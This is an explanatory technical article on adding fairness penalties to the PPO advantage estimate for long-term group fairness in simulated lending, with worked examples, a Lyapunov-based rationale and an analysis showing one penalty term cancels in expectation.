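# Fairness penalties on the advantage function in reinforcement learning

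## Group fairness over time and how a policy is trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its rule for acting to collect more reward in the long run. Researchers have tried it on decisions about people, such as which loan applicants a bank should accept. Group fairness means that people from different demographic groups fare alike on some statistical measure of such decisions. Most work on group fairness treats each decision in isolation, but one lending decision can affect later ones. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, give the usual example: a bank grants a loan, the borrower defaults, and the resulting drop in credit score counts against the borrower's next application. Long-term fairness is fairness over the whole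 sequence of decisions.

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, proposed training decision rules to stay fair across groups over time by subtracting a fairness penalty from the advantage, the quantity the learning algorithm uses to determine which actions to repeat. The method draws on fair classification and policy optimisation, two fields with little shared vocabulary, and both are easiest to see in the example of a simulated bank.

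### A simulated bank

The bank comes from a set of simulations that Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues at Google released in 2020. In *ML-fairness-gym*, Srinivasan (2020) describes the bank as a deliberately simplified version of lending, with little more than a single feedback loop.

Applicants arrive one after another, drawn evenly from two groups. Each has a discrete credit score, from 1 to 7 in the version Yu and colleagues used, and group 2 starts with a lower average score. The bank sees each applicant's score and group, then approves or rejects the loan. If the bank approves, the simulator randomly determines whether the applicant repays, with repayment more likely at higher scores. Repayment raises the applicant's score and the group's average, while default lowers both. People can apply again, so the bank's earlier decisions change the population of later applicants.

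The bank's reward at each step is the change in its cash,

$$r_t = B_{t+1} - B_t ,$$

where $B_t$ is its cash reserve at step $t$ (Yu and colleagues also multiply this by a constant weight). A repaid loan gives a positive reward, a default a negative one, and a rejection gives zero.

*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) argues for simulation because the standard credit datasets are snapshots taken under one fixed acceptance rule, so they cannot show how the population would have changed under another. Measuring the long-term harm of a bad rule on real people would require deploying a rule that is expected to fail, which is hard to defend ethically and conflicts with fair-lending regulation. However, every simulated result depends on the simulator's assumptions. In the 2020 bank, for instance, the two groups keep applying at the same rate no matter how often the bank rejects them. *Simulating Eutopia*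 instead lets a group's application rate respond to the decisions it has seen. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) still tests on a lending environment similar to the 2020 bank, with ten score levels instead of seven.

### Two measures of group fairness

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity looks only at applicants who would repay, and requires the bank to approve the same share of those. That share is the true positive rate:

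$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{approved and would repay}}{\text{all who would repay}} .$$

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro introduced the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), along with a stricter one, equalized odds, which also equalises the approval rate among people who would default. A perfect predictor always satisfies both criteria, which is part of their appeal. But if the groups repay at different rates, a bank that approves exactly the people who will repay violates demographic parity.

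Take ten applicants from each group (the numbers are invented).

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 6 | 3 |
| Approved, would default | 1 | 1 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 2 | 1 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 1 | 5 |
| Approval rate | 7/10 = 70% | 4/10 = 40% |
| True positive rate | 6/8 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |

Equality of opportunity holds exactly here, but demographic parity fails by 30 percentage points. To achieve parity without changing approvals in group 1, the bank has to approve seven people in group 2, but only four people in that group would repay. If the bank approves all four, the true positive rate is 100% in group 2 and 75% in group 1, so equality of opportunity fails. The only way to satisfy both criteria is to approve three of the four along with four people who will default, which would not benefit group 2.

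The disparity Δ is the size of the gap on the chosen measure. In this table, it is 0 for equality of opportunity and 0.3 for demographic parity. For lending, Yu and colleagues use the gap in true positive rates, which a simulator can compute because the repayment probabilities are known. A real bank could not fill in the third row of the table, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay.

### How a fair decision can leave a group worse off

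Neither measure looks at what happens to people after the decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, added that part in the simplest way they could, with a model that runs for a single step. Let $p_j(x)$ be the share of group $j$ with score $x$, $\tau_j(x)$ the probability that the bank approves such a person, and $\rho(x)$ the probability that the person repays. Repayment moves the score by $c_+$ and default by $c_-$, a negative number. The expected change for a borrower with score $x$ is then

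$$h(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x)),$$

and the group's average score changes by

$$M_j = \sum_x p_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,h(x).$$

A policy causes improvement in the group if $M_j$ is positive, stagnation if it is zero, and active harm if it is negative. Liu and colleagues also use the term relative harm for a policy that leaves the group's average score lower than an unconstrained, profit-maximising bank would have left it. A group can suffer relative harm even if its average score rises.

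In their test on real credit scores, a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default takes away 150. Setting $h(x)$ to zero gives the borrower's break-even point: a loan helps, on average, anyone who repays with probability above 2/3. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank needs a repayment probability above 80%. Applicants between 67% and 80% would therefore gain from a loan on which the bank expects to lose money. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call them investment candidates. Both sides expect to gain from a loan above 80% and to lose from one below 67%. As long as the bank's threshold is higher than the borrower's, the bank cannot expect to profit from loans that lower the borrower's score on average. Liu and colleagues think this is the normal case, because a lender risks the principal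 to earn only the interest. Under that assumption, they prove that a profit-maximising bank never causes active harm.

Suppose a bank applies a fairness rule when it lends to two groups. Group 2 has 100 members, of whom 40 repay with probability 0.9, 10 with probability 0.7 and 50 with probability 0.3. Group 1 is much larger, and the bank lends to 80% of it.

| Loans to group 2 | Change in the group's average score | Outcome |
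|---|---|---|
| 40 (maximum profit) | +21.0 | improvement |
| 50 (adds the investment candidates) | +21.75 | best possible for the group |
| 60 | +13.5 | improvement, but relative harm |
| 80 (demographic parity) | −3.0 | active harm |

The bank could also reach parity by lending less to group 1, but group 1 is so large that this would cost more than the bad loans to group 2, so the bank over-lends to group 2. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the smaller the disadvantaged group's share of the population, the more parity raises its lending rate, and that past some point the defaults outweigh the repayments.

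Liu and colleagues found the same thing in 301,536 credit scores from 2003, labelled by race, when they computed the lending thresholds that each rule would produce. With a loss-to-profit ratio of 4 to 1, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers. Equality of opportunity did not, and gave results close to profit maximisation. At 10 to 1, neither fairness rule lowered black borrowers' average score, presumably because a bank that needs a 91% chance of repayment lends so cautiously that the common lending rate stays low. But equality of opportunity isn't reliably the safer choice. Liu and colleagues also construct cases in which it harms the disadvantaged group and demographic parity helps, and others in which it makes the bank lend less to that group than it would if it only maximised profit.

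One of their side results matters for any method built on penalties. If the bank's objective includes a penalty for the gap instead of a hard constraint, its policy moves from the profit-maximising one towards the fully constrained one as the penalty weight grows. The penalty moves the policy in the same direction as the constraint would, but the distance depends on the weight.

In *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) point out two gaps in the model. A refused applicant's score stays the same, although being refused may itself cause financial trouble, and the bank loses nothing by turning away someone who would have repaid. Liu and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, because in their model a group falls further behind the other if the bank wrongly refuses its members more often.

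A single step also can't show what happens when the bank applies its rule a hundred times, so the Google simulations were used to study this. Srinivasan reports that a bank bound by equality of opportunity gave group 2 significantly more loans than a profit-maximising bank did, but the credit gap between the groups still widened. Whether group 2 was better off therefore depends on whether one counts loans or credit scores. Equalising true positive rates at every step also did not equalise them over the whole run. A bank that plans ahead can also fail to achieve long-term fairness. In the bank-loan simulation of *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adding a traditional fairness constraint to a long-term objective was not enough.

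### From decisions to returns

All the rules so far are thresholds that somebody worked out by hand. Reinforcement learning searches for the rule instead, and to do so it needs the problem in the form of a Markov decision process. This has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $f(s'\mid s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how things got there. For the bank, the state covers its cash, the scores in both groups and the applicant now waiting; the actions are approve and reject. (The network that Yu and colleagues trained saw only the applicant's score and group, so it had to act without a view of the population.)

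A policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it is a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that the policy collects, and training looks for the parameters that make its expected value as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right].$$

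With $\gamma = 0.99$, a dollar earned a hundred steps from now counts for about 37 cents. Because later rewards count, a bank that maximises return may, unlike the one-step bank, accept a small expected loss on an investment candidate today if the higher score makes that person a profitable customer later. How often this is profitable depends on the discount factor and on how soon the person comes back.

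Two more quantities turn the return into a signal about single decisions. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards if the bank follows its current policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ first and follows the policy after that. The advantage is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Suppose a policy approves applicants with a score of 4 with probability 0.6. If approval leads to an expected return of 10.5 and rejection to 10.0, the value of the state is 0.6 × 10.5 + 0.4 × 10.0 = 10.3. Approving then has an advantage of +0.2 and rejecting has an advantage of −0.3. Advantages weighted by the policy's probabilities always average to zero, so they rank the actions within a state but do not measure how good the state itself is.

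### Policy gradients and PPO

Policy gradient methods change $\theta$ in the direction

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage and the average runs over a batch of $N$ recorded decisions. The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction that makes the recorded action more likely. Multiplying by the advantage sets the sign and the strength of the push. After a positive advantage the policy takes that action more often in similar states, and after a negative one less often. An advantage near zero leaves things roughly as they were.

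Nobody knows the true advantage, so the algorithm has to estimate it from the rewards it has seen. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, do this with a second learned function, an approximation of $V$ trained to match the returns that the policy actually got. For each step they compute

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which measures how much better the step turned out than the value function had predicted. The advantage estimate adds up these surprises, giving less weight to later ones:

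$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The sum stops at the end of the recorded stretch, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead it effectively looks.

The plain gradient has a practical weakness. Data are expensive to collect, so one would like to take several steps on the same batch, and doing that often changes the policy so much in one go that it wrecks what the policy had already learned. Schulman and colleagues' remedy, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, limits how much an update can gain from moving away from the old policy. Let $R_t$ be the ratio of the recorded action's new probability to its old one, and let $C_t$ be the same ratio kept within the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. PPO maximises

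$$J^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min\left(R_t\,\hat A_t,\ C_t\,\hat A_t\right),$$

typically with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Clipping, the step from $R_t$ to $C_t$, then replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of that range.

The policy approves the applicant from the earlier example with probability 0.6. If approval has a positive advantage, raising that probability increases the objective only up to 0.72, where the ratio reaches 1.2. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 0.48, where the ratio reaches 0.8. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided. When an update has moved an action's probability the wrong way, the unclipped term applies, so the gradient can still correct the mistake.

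Schulman and colleagues compared policy updates on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the update. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from the same objective, although it aims to replace the clipping.

Clipping applies to the probability ratio, not the advantage. At the start of an update, a decision with twice the advantage of another in the same batch has twice the weight in the gradient. Adding a term to $\hat A_t$ or subtracting one therefore directly changes what the policy learns.

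### What the reward leaves out

The reward enters each $\delta_t$, the $\delta_t$ add up to the advantage, and the advantage determines which way the probabilities move. For the simulated bank, the reward is only the change in cash. Two policies that earn the same money have the same return, so PPO can't distinguish between them, even if one approves good borrowers from both groups equally and the other turns away half the good borrowers in group 2. If the less equal policy earns slightly more, PPO will favour it.

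So fairness has to enter training at some other point. One option is to deduct from the reward whenever the disparity is too large. Yu and colleagues object that somebody must then decide in advance how many dollars a given amount of disparity is worth, and that a learner trained on the combined score may settle for small, safe gains to avoid the deduction. Constrained reinforcement learning instead maximises return while keeping a separate expected cost under a limit. Yu and colleagues object that such algorithms can take much longer to train, and that the policy may still break the limit often after any finite amount of training. They propose leaving the reward unchanged and modifying the advantage estimate $\hat A_t$.

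## The fairness penalty and the algorithm that uses it

The method measures the disparity $\Delta(s)$ at every step, which for lending is the gap in true positive rates over all the decisions made so far. Yu and colleagues replace PPO's advantage estimate with

$$\hat A^{\text{reg}}_t = \beta_0\,\hat A_t + \beta_1\,T_t + \beta_2\,D_t ,$$

where

$$T_t = \min\bigl(0,\ \omega-\Delta(s_t)\bigr), \qquad D_t = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \Delta(s_t)\le\omega\\ \min\bigl(0,\ \Delta(s_t)-\Delta(s_{t+1})\bigr) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

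Here $\omega$ is the tolerance, the disparity below which no penalty applies, and $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive weights that the user tunes. The two terms after the ordinary advantage form the advantage regulariser. (In machine learning, a regulariser is an extra term that steers training towards solutions with some desired property.)

The value-thresholding term $T_t$ is zero when the disparity is within the tolerance, and above that it grows in proportion to the excess. With a tolerance of 0.05, a disparity of 0.06 gives a penalty of 0.01 before weighting, and a disparity of 0.25 gives a penalty of 0.20.

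$D_t$ is the decrease-in-violation term. It compares the disparity before and after a decision, and it applies only if the bank was already over the tolerance. The term deducts any increase in the disparity and is zero if the disparity shrank, so the bank gets no bonus for improvement. Yu and colleagues describe this as a penalty whenever the violation fails to decrease, but the formula is slightly more lenient because an unchanged disparity also gives zero.

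Both terms apply only when $\Delta(s_t)$, the disparity before the decision, exceeds the tolerance. A decision that raises the disparity from 0.04 to 0.12 therefore incurs no penalty, even though it crosses the tolerance. The deductions begin with the next decision.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* drops the decrease-in-violation term and keeps only value-thresholding. One of its fairness measures is the gap between groups in the share of people who are qualified. For this measure, the paper also replaces $\Delta(s_t)$ with $\Delta(s_{t+1})$, because a decision can change who will be qualified at the next step but not who is qualified now, so a penalty on the current gap would not depend on the decision.

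### One lending decision by hand

Suppose the gap in true positive rates is 0.20, with group 1 ahead, and the tolerance is 0.05. The bank approves an applicant who would repay, and the ordinary advantage of approving is 0.30. The approval widens the gap to, say, 0.23 if the applicant belongs to group 1, or narrows it to 0.15 if the applicant belongs to group 2. The weights are $\beta_0 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0.5$.

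| | Gap rises to 0.23 | Gap falls to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advantage | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Value-thresholding | 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.20) = −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Decrease-in-violation | 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.23) = −0.015 | 0 |
| Regularised advantage | 0.210 | 0.225 |

Most of the deduction is the same in both columns because the bank already had a gap of 0.20 before the decision. The deduction is only 0.015 larger for the approval that widened the gap than for the one that narrowed it. Both results are still positive, so PPO makes both approvals more likely, but by less than it would without the penalty. If the ordinary advantage had been 0.08, the results would have been −0.010 and 0.005, and PPO would have made the approval in group 1 less likely.

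### The training loop

Yu and colleagues call the algorithm POCAR, for Policy Optimization with Constraint Advantage Regularization. In their experiments they label the same thing A-PPO. It trains two neural networks, the policy and the value function, and repeats the following round:

1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes, each a fresh run of the simulation. At every step, compute the disparity before and after the decision.
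2. Store each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the two disparities.
3. Draw a batch of records and estimate their advantages from the rewards and the value function. Any standard estimator will do.
4. Add the two penalty terms, using the stored disparities.
5. Take a clipped PPO step on the policy, with the regularised advantage in place of the ordinary one.
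6. Fit the value function to the discounted rewards.

The algorithm repeats steps 3 to 6 several times, then discards the records and collects new ones with the updated policy. The only additions to plain PPO are the two disparities in each record and the sum in step 4, so the method combines easily with existing code.

Step 6 uses the bank's rewards alone, so the value function carries no trace of the penalty. This is the main difference from R-PPO, the variant that Yu and colleagues built for comparison. R-PPO adds some version of $-\max(0, \Delta_t-\omega)$ to the reward, which is the value-thresholding term written another way. Once it is part of the reward, though, the penalty passes through the value function and the discounted sum, so it also lowers the advantage of earlier decisions that led to the disparity. In A-PPO, a penalty affects only the step at which it arises. (A third variant,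 G-PPO, maximises reward with no fairness term at all.)

In the lending and vaccination test cases, Yu and colleagues apply min-max normalisation to each of the three terms before weighting and adding them, a step the published pseudocode leaves out. They do this to make training more stable. The normalisation rescales a set of values to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the smallest value from each and dividing by the range. In the third test case, where a monitor divides its attention among sites at which incidents occur, they used the raw terms.

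Normalisation keeps the penalty's effect from depending on the unit of currency. The advantage is measured in money, while the disparity is a fraction between 0 and 1. Without normalisation, if the simulator counted cash in cents instead of dollars, the advantage would be a hundred times larger and the same penalty would hardly matter.

But it also makes the mildest penalty in the set 1 and the harshest 0, whatever their original sizes. If the set is a training batch, a batch with gaps between 0.06 and 0.07 ends up with the same spread of penalties as one with gaps between 0.06 and 0.50. The ordinary advantage also loses its sign, because its lowest value becomes 0, unless a later step centres the sum again. The worked example above applies the published lending weights to raw terms, so it illustrates the formula but does not reproduce the numbers in an actual lending run.

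### The argument from control theory

Yu and colleagues took the design of the two terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a system near a target state. They treat long-term fairness as a stability problem in which the policy should reduce the disparity over time and then keep it below the tolerance.

An equilibrium is a state in which the system stays once it gets there. It is stable if a system that starts close enough to it remains close for ever, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it. Checking this directly would mean following every possible path. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way around that in the 1890s, which is to look for a single function $V$ of the state that meets three conditions:

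- $V$ is zero at the equilibrium.
- $V$ is positive everywhere else.
- $V$ falls along every path of the system, except at the equilibrium itself.

The rate at which $V$ changes along a path is its Lie derivative,

$$L_f V(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\,\dot x_i ,$$

where $\dot x_i$ is the speed at which the $i$-th component of the state changes. Take a system with one variable that moves according to $\dot x = -x$, and try $V(x) = x^2$. The Lie derivative is $2x \cdot (-x) = -2x^2$, which is negative everywhere except at zero. $V$ therefore keeps falling until $x$ reaches zero, and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The proof works without solving for a single path.

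In the fairness version, the disparity replaces $V$, and the tolerated range below $\omega$ replaces the equilibrium. Computing the Lie derivative requires the equations of motion, which a reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't have, so Yu and colleagues approximate it from two consecutive sampled states, as the change in $V$ divided by the time between them. With one decision per time unit, this is $\Delta(s_{t+1})-\Delta(s_t)$. The decrease-in-violation term penalises positive values of that difference, which makes it a soft version of Lyapunov's third condition.

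The idea of putting such a term into the advantage came from robotics. Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, trained controllers for simulated pendulums, quadrotors and cars with the advantage

$$(1-\beta)\,\hat A_t + \beta \min\bigl(0,\ -\hat L V(s_t)\bigr),$$

where $\hat L V$ is the sampled estimate of the Lie derivative. Sicun Gao is the senior author of both papers, and the family resemblance is clear. The penalty is again one-sided: an action that raises $V$ loses some of its advantage, and an action that lowers $V$ gains nothing.

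Chang and Gao, however, represent $V$ with a neural network and train it to satisfy Lyapunov's conditions. They penalise the network wherever $V$ is negative, wherever $V$ rises along a sampled path, and whenever $V$ is not zero at the target. They also keep retraining it, because every change to the policy changes how the controlled system moves. Yu and colleagues instead use a fairness measure chosen for ethical or legal reasons, and nothing ensures that it behaves like a Lyapunov function. For instance, the gap in true positive rates is zero in many states, with high credit scores or low ones, and the next applicant can move the bank out of any of them, so zero disparity need not be an equilibrium.

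Even a well-chosen $V$ would not give the penalised policy a guarantee, because Lyapunov's third condition has to hold at every state in the region and a batch of samples covers only some of them. Chang and Gao can estimate the derivative only at sampled states, so they do not expect their own method to certify a true Lyapunov function. Repayment in the simulated bank is also partly random, so a gap that shrank on one recorded step could have grown after the same decision in the same state.

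The penalty is also soft. In the worked example, the approval that widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.23 still had a regularised advantage of +0.21. Lyapunov's condition forbids any such step, but A-PPO allows it, and even trains the policy to repeat it, if the expected profit is large enough.

Chang and Gao recover a weaker guarantee, and their method shows how much is missing in the fairness case. They use a result from *Almost Lyapunov functions for nonlinear systems* (2020), by Shenyu Liu, Daniel Liberzon and Vadim Zharnitsky, which allows $V$ to fail the third condition on scattered patches of the state space if each patch is small enough. A system that starts well inside the region then stays inside it and converges to somewhere near the equilibrium, though perhaps not to it exactly.

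To check this, one divides the state space into a grid of cells and tests the derivative at the centre of each. The cells must be small enough that the derivative cannot change much within one, so choosing their size requires a known limit on how sharply the derivative varies. For the pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, Chang and Gao found a region around the upright position where only a few sparse patches failed the test. When they fitted a function to a controller trained with plain PPO, they found many more violations and could not find such a region.

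The guarantee therefore comes from checking the finished controller. The penalty during training only makes the controller more likely to pass. Yu and colleagues ran no such check, and they probably could not have done so with the same tools, because the bank's state changes in discrete random jumps and its disparity has no derivative to bound.

Yu and colleagues are fairly open about this. They call the third condition a "soft requirement" in their method, and their conference poster lists a stricter version based on control theory as future work. In the paper's conclusion, they also write that the approach guarantees optimality under the chosen objective and constraints, but they give no proof. Yu's master's thesis, *Policy Optimization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2024), repeats the formula, the algorithm and the Lyapunov argument unchanged. Lyapunov theory is best read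 here as the source of a sensible heuristic, which is to penalise high disparity and to penalise it more when it is rising.

### Why not the reward, and why not a constraint

Yu and colleagues' objections to a penalty in the reward and to constrained training are the main argument for the method.

Somebody has to set the weight of a penalty in the reward by hand, so anyone who dislikes the resulting policy can ask whether the weight has a questionable trade-off built into it. The small, safe gains that such a penalty may encourage are a form of reward hacking, in which a learner scores well on the stated reward through behaviour its designers did not want. For example, a bank that refuses every loan applicant has a true positive rate of zero in both groups, and hence no disparity. If the penalty is heavy enough, refusing everyone may be the highest-scoring policy. On the poster, Yu and colleagues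 describe their alternative as a change to "how-to-optimize" that leaves "what-to-optimize" alone.

A-PPO probably does not solve either problem. It also has weights that somebody must set by hand. Multiplying all three by the same number mostly changes the size of the learning steps, so the choices that matter are two ratios and the tolerance, one more choice than R-PPO needs. The weights still determine how much profit the bank gives up for a given gain in parity, since otherwise the penalty would not affect the final policy. They are also harder to interpret. A weight in the reward is a price in dollars per step for each point of disparity, and people can argue about whether that price is right. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ have no such interpretation, especially after normalisation. Reward hacking also remains possible, because a bank that refuses everyone avoids every deduction in A-PPO,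 as it does in R-PPO. The unchanged profit term discourages that policy in both algorithms.

Yu and colleagues object that the constraint in constrained reinforcement learning applies only to an expectation, and that the algorithms are guaranteed to satisfy it only as training time goes to infinity. Individual runs can have higher disparities than the average. For example, a bank with a disparity of 0 in half its runs and 0.10 in the other half has an average of 0.05. This is a fair criticism of constrained training, but A-PPO has no guarantee either, whether training is finite or goes on indefinitely. The two methods therefore have to be compared on how well they work in practice and how long they take.

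The evidence favours A-PPO on speed, though the margin depends on the competitor. In the attention-allocation test, Yu and colleagues found that it trained two to three times faster than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a well-known constrained algorithm from 2017. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* gives training times, in minutes per 500,000 steps, for a newer constrained algorithm, FOCOPS, in three other simulations.

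| | Lending | Bail decisions | School admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.34 | 8.45 | 12.76 |
| A-PPO | 7.75 | 8.76 | 13.14 |
| FOCOPS | 10.68 | 9.32 | 12.13 |

The fairness penalty adds 3% to 6% to the training time of plain PPO, so it takes as little extra compute as Yu and colleagues promised. FOCOPS took 38% longer than A-PPO on lending and 6% longer on bail decisions, but it was 8% faster on school admission, where each person has 126 features instead of 10 or 13. The objection that constrained training is slow applies much more to CPO than to FOCOPS.

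## How the penalty changes what the policy learns

A penalty that takes little compute is useful only if it moves the policy towards fairer decisions. Yu and colleagues tested this with simulations but did not analyse the gradient. The derivations below are not in their paper and use only its formula and the policy gradient. They suggest that one of the two penalty terms has almost no effect.

### The value-thresholding term cancels out

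The policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the recorded action's log-probability. Suppose the advantage contains a number $b$ that does not depend on whether the bank approves or refuses. Averaged over the actions the policy might take, the contribution of $b$ is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\; b\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) \;=\; b\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s) \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0 .$$

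The first step holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The second holds because the action probabilities add up to 1 for any parameter values.

In the lending decision worked through earlier, the value-thresholding term was −0.075 after weighting. Suppose the bank approves such applicants with probability 0.6. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of approval, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.4 for an approval and −0.6 for a refusal. Approvals contribute 0.6 × 0.4 × (−0.075) = −0.018 and refusals contribute 0.4 × (−0.6) × (−0.075) = +0.018. The penalty makes whichever action the bank takes less likely, and these effects cancel on average.

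With two actions and an approval probability of $p$, the expected push on the log-odds is

$$p(1-p)\,\bigl(\hat A_{\text{approve}}-\hat A_{\text{refuse}}\bigr),$$

so only the difference between the two advantages matters. The value-thresholding term takes the same 0.075 off both. A single recorded approval does get a weaker push, but the refusals in the data make up for it on average. PPO relies on the same property when it subtracts $V(s)$ from the action value, which reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning.

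The argument depends on the algorithm measuring the disparity before the decision, as it does in both the paper's pseudocode and Yu's thesis. The lending policy cannot see the disparity, but the cancellation still holds because the bank draws its action from the same probabilities whatever the disparity is. An implementation that, unlike the pseudocode, measured $\Delta_t$ after the decision would not have this problem. The code is public in the "pocar" repository of the GitHub account ericyangyu.

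*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* avoids the problem for its qualification measure by penalising $\Delta_{t+1}$, but keeps $\Delta_t$ for the gaps in accuracy and true positive rates. Using $\Delta_t$ for these gaps is easier to defend here than in A-PPO, because the paper defines both gaps at step $t$ from the decisions taken at step $t$. In A-PPO, the true positive rates cover only earlier decisions, so the reason for switching to $\Delta_{t+1}$ applies to them too.

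The algorithm in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* also has no decrease-in-violation term, yet it brought the lending gap below the tolerance. This does not show that value-thresholding works in A-PPO, because the algorithm's timing is different and it has another term that encourages the bank to accept more people. Running A-PPO with one penalty term switched off would be a cleaner test, but Yu and colleagues report no such run.

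### What remains of the term

The cancellation is exact only when the update is averaged over infinitely many decisions and has no clipping. In a finite batch, approvals and refusals do not occur in exactly their expected proportions, so some of the penalty remains as noise. This noise should be small in the lending task, because the policy distinguishes only 14 kinds of applicant (seven scores in two groups) and a batch can contain many decisions about each. The attention-allocation task has many more possible states and actions. Yu and colleagues also gave the value-thresholding term a weight of 0.32 in that task and the ordinary advantage a weight of 0.05, which amplifies the noise relative to the reward signal.

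Clipping has a more systematic effect. Suppose again that the bank approves with probability 0.6, that approving has an ordinary advantage of 0.05 and that refusing has one of −0.075. PPO's objective rises until the approval probability reaches 0.72. Subtracting 0.075 from both advantages gives −0.025 and −0.150. Refusing is still worse by the same amount, so the update starts in the same direction with the same strength. But once the refusal probability has fallen from 0.40 to 0.32, clipping removes any gain from lowering it further. Because approving now has a slightly negative advantage, raising its probability beyond that point lowers the objective, which therefore peaks at an approval probability of 0.68.

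The penalty has shortened the update without changing its direction. It would do the same for an applicant from either group, so the policy can't learn from this which decisions would narrow the gap. The penalty also has this effect only if training takes enough steps on one batch to reach the clipping limit.

Normalisation doesn't make the term effective either. If the minimum and range used in min-max normalisation come from a large batch, a single decision hardly affects them, and the result still cancels. Many PPO implementations also standardise the advantages, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The loss function in DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement learning library, takes advantages in this form. A value-thresholding term that varies from step to step then increases the standard deviation and so shrinks every push, including those from profit. The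 policy would again learn more slowly without becoming fairer. If the term doubled the variance, for example, the pushes would shrink by 29%.

### A penalty that looks one step ahead

The decrease-in-violation term depends on the action, but it bypasses the value function and the discounted sum, so it counts only the change in violation one step after each decision.

Adding the penalty to the advantage gives the same expected gradient as treating it as a second reward with a discount factor of zero. With $\gamma = 0$, an action's advantage is its immediate penalty minus the average penalty in that state. The average is the same for every action, so it cancels in the expected gradient, as the value-thresholding term does. With the usual settings, A-PPO therefore trains the bank's policy with a per-step discount factor of 0.99 for profit and 0 for unfairness.

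Suppose the disparity is 0.20 and the tolerance is 0.05. Action A leads to 0.15 and then to 0.30. Action B leads to 0.22 and then to 0.05.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity after one step | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Disparity after two steps | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Decrease-in-violation term in A-PPO | 0 | −0.02 |
| Discounted sum of the two disparities | 0.447 | 0.270 |
| Discounted later penalties in R-PPO | −0.344 | −0.168 |

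A-PPO penalises B but not A, although B leads to much less disparity overall. After A, disparity rises from 0.15 to 0.30, but A-PPO applies the resulting −0.15 penalty to the next decision. If the disparity was going to rise whatever the bank did next, every possible next action receives the same penalty, so it cancels out and the policy learns nothing from the larger of the two changes.

R-PPO gets this example right, because a penalty in the reward also counts against earlier decisions. Action A leads to excesses over the tolerance of 0.10 and 0.25, and action B to excesses of 0.17 and 0. Discounted at 0.99, they lower the action value of A by 0.176 more than that of B, for a penalty weight of 1. (Both actions also share the penalty for the initial disparity of 0.20, which cancels.)

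An action like A can occur in the attention-allocation task, where the disparity is the largest gap between sites in the share of incidents discovered so far. Sending all the attention to the site with the lowest share may narrow the gap immediately. But the incident rate rises by a fixed amount at every site that gets no attention, so the monitor may miss many more incidents at the other sites in later steps.

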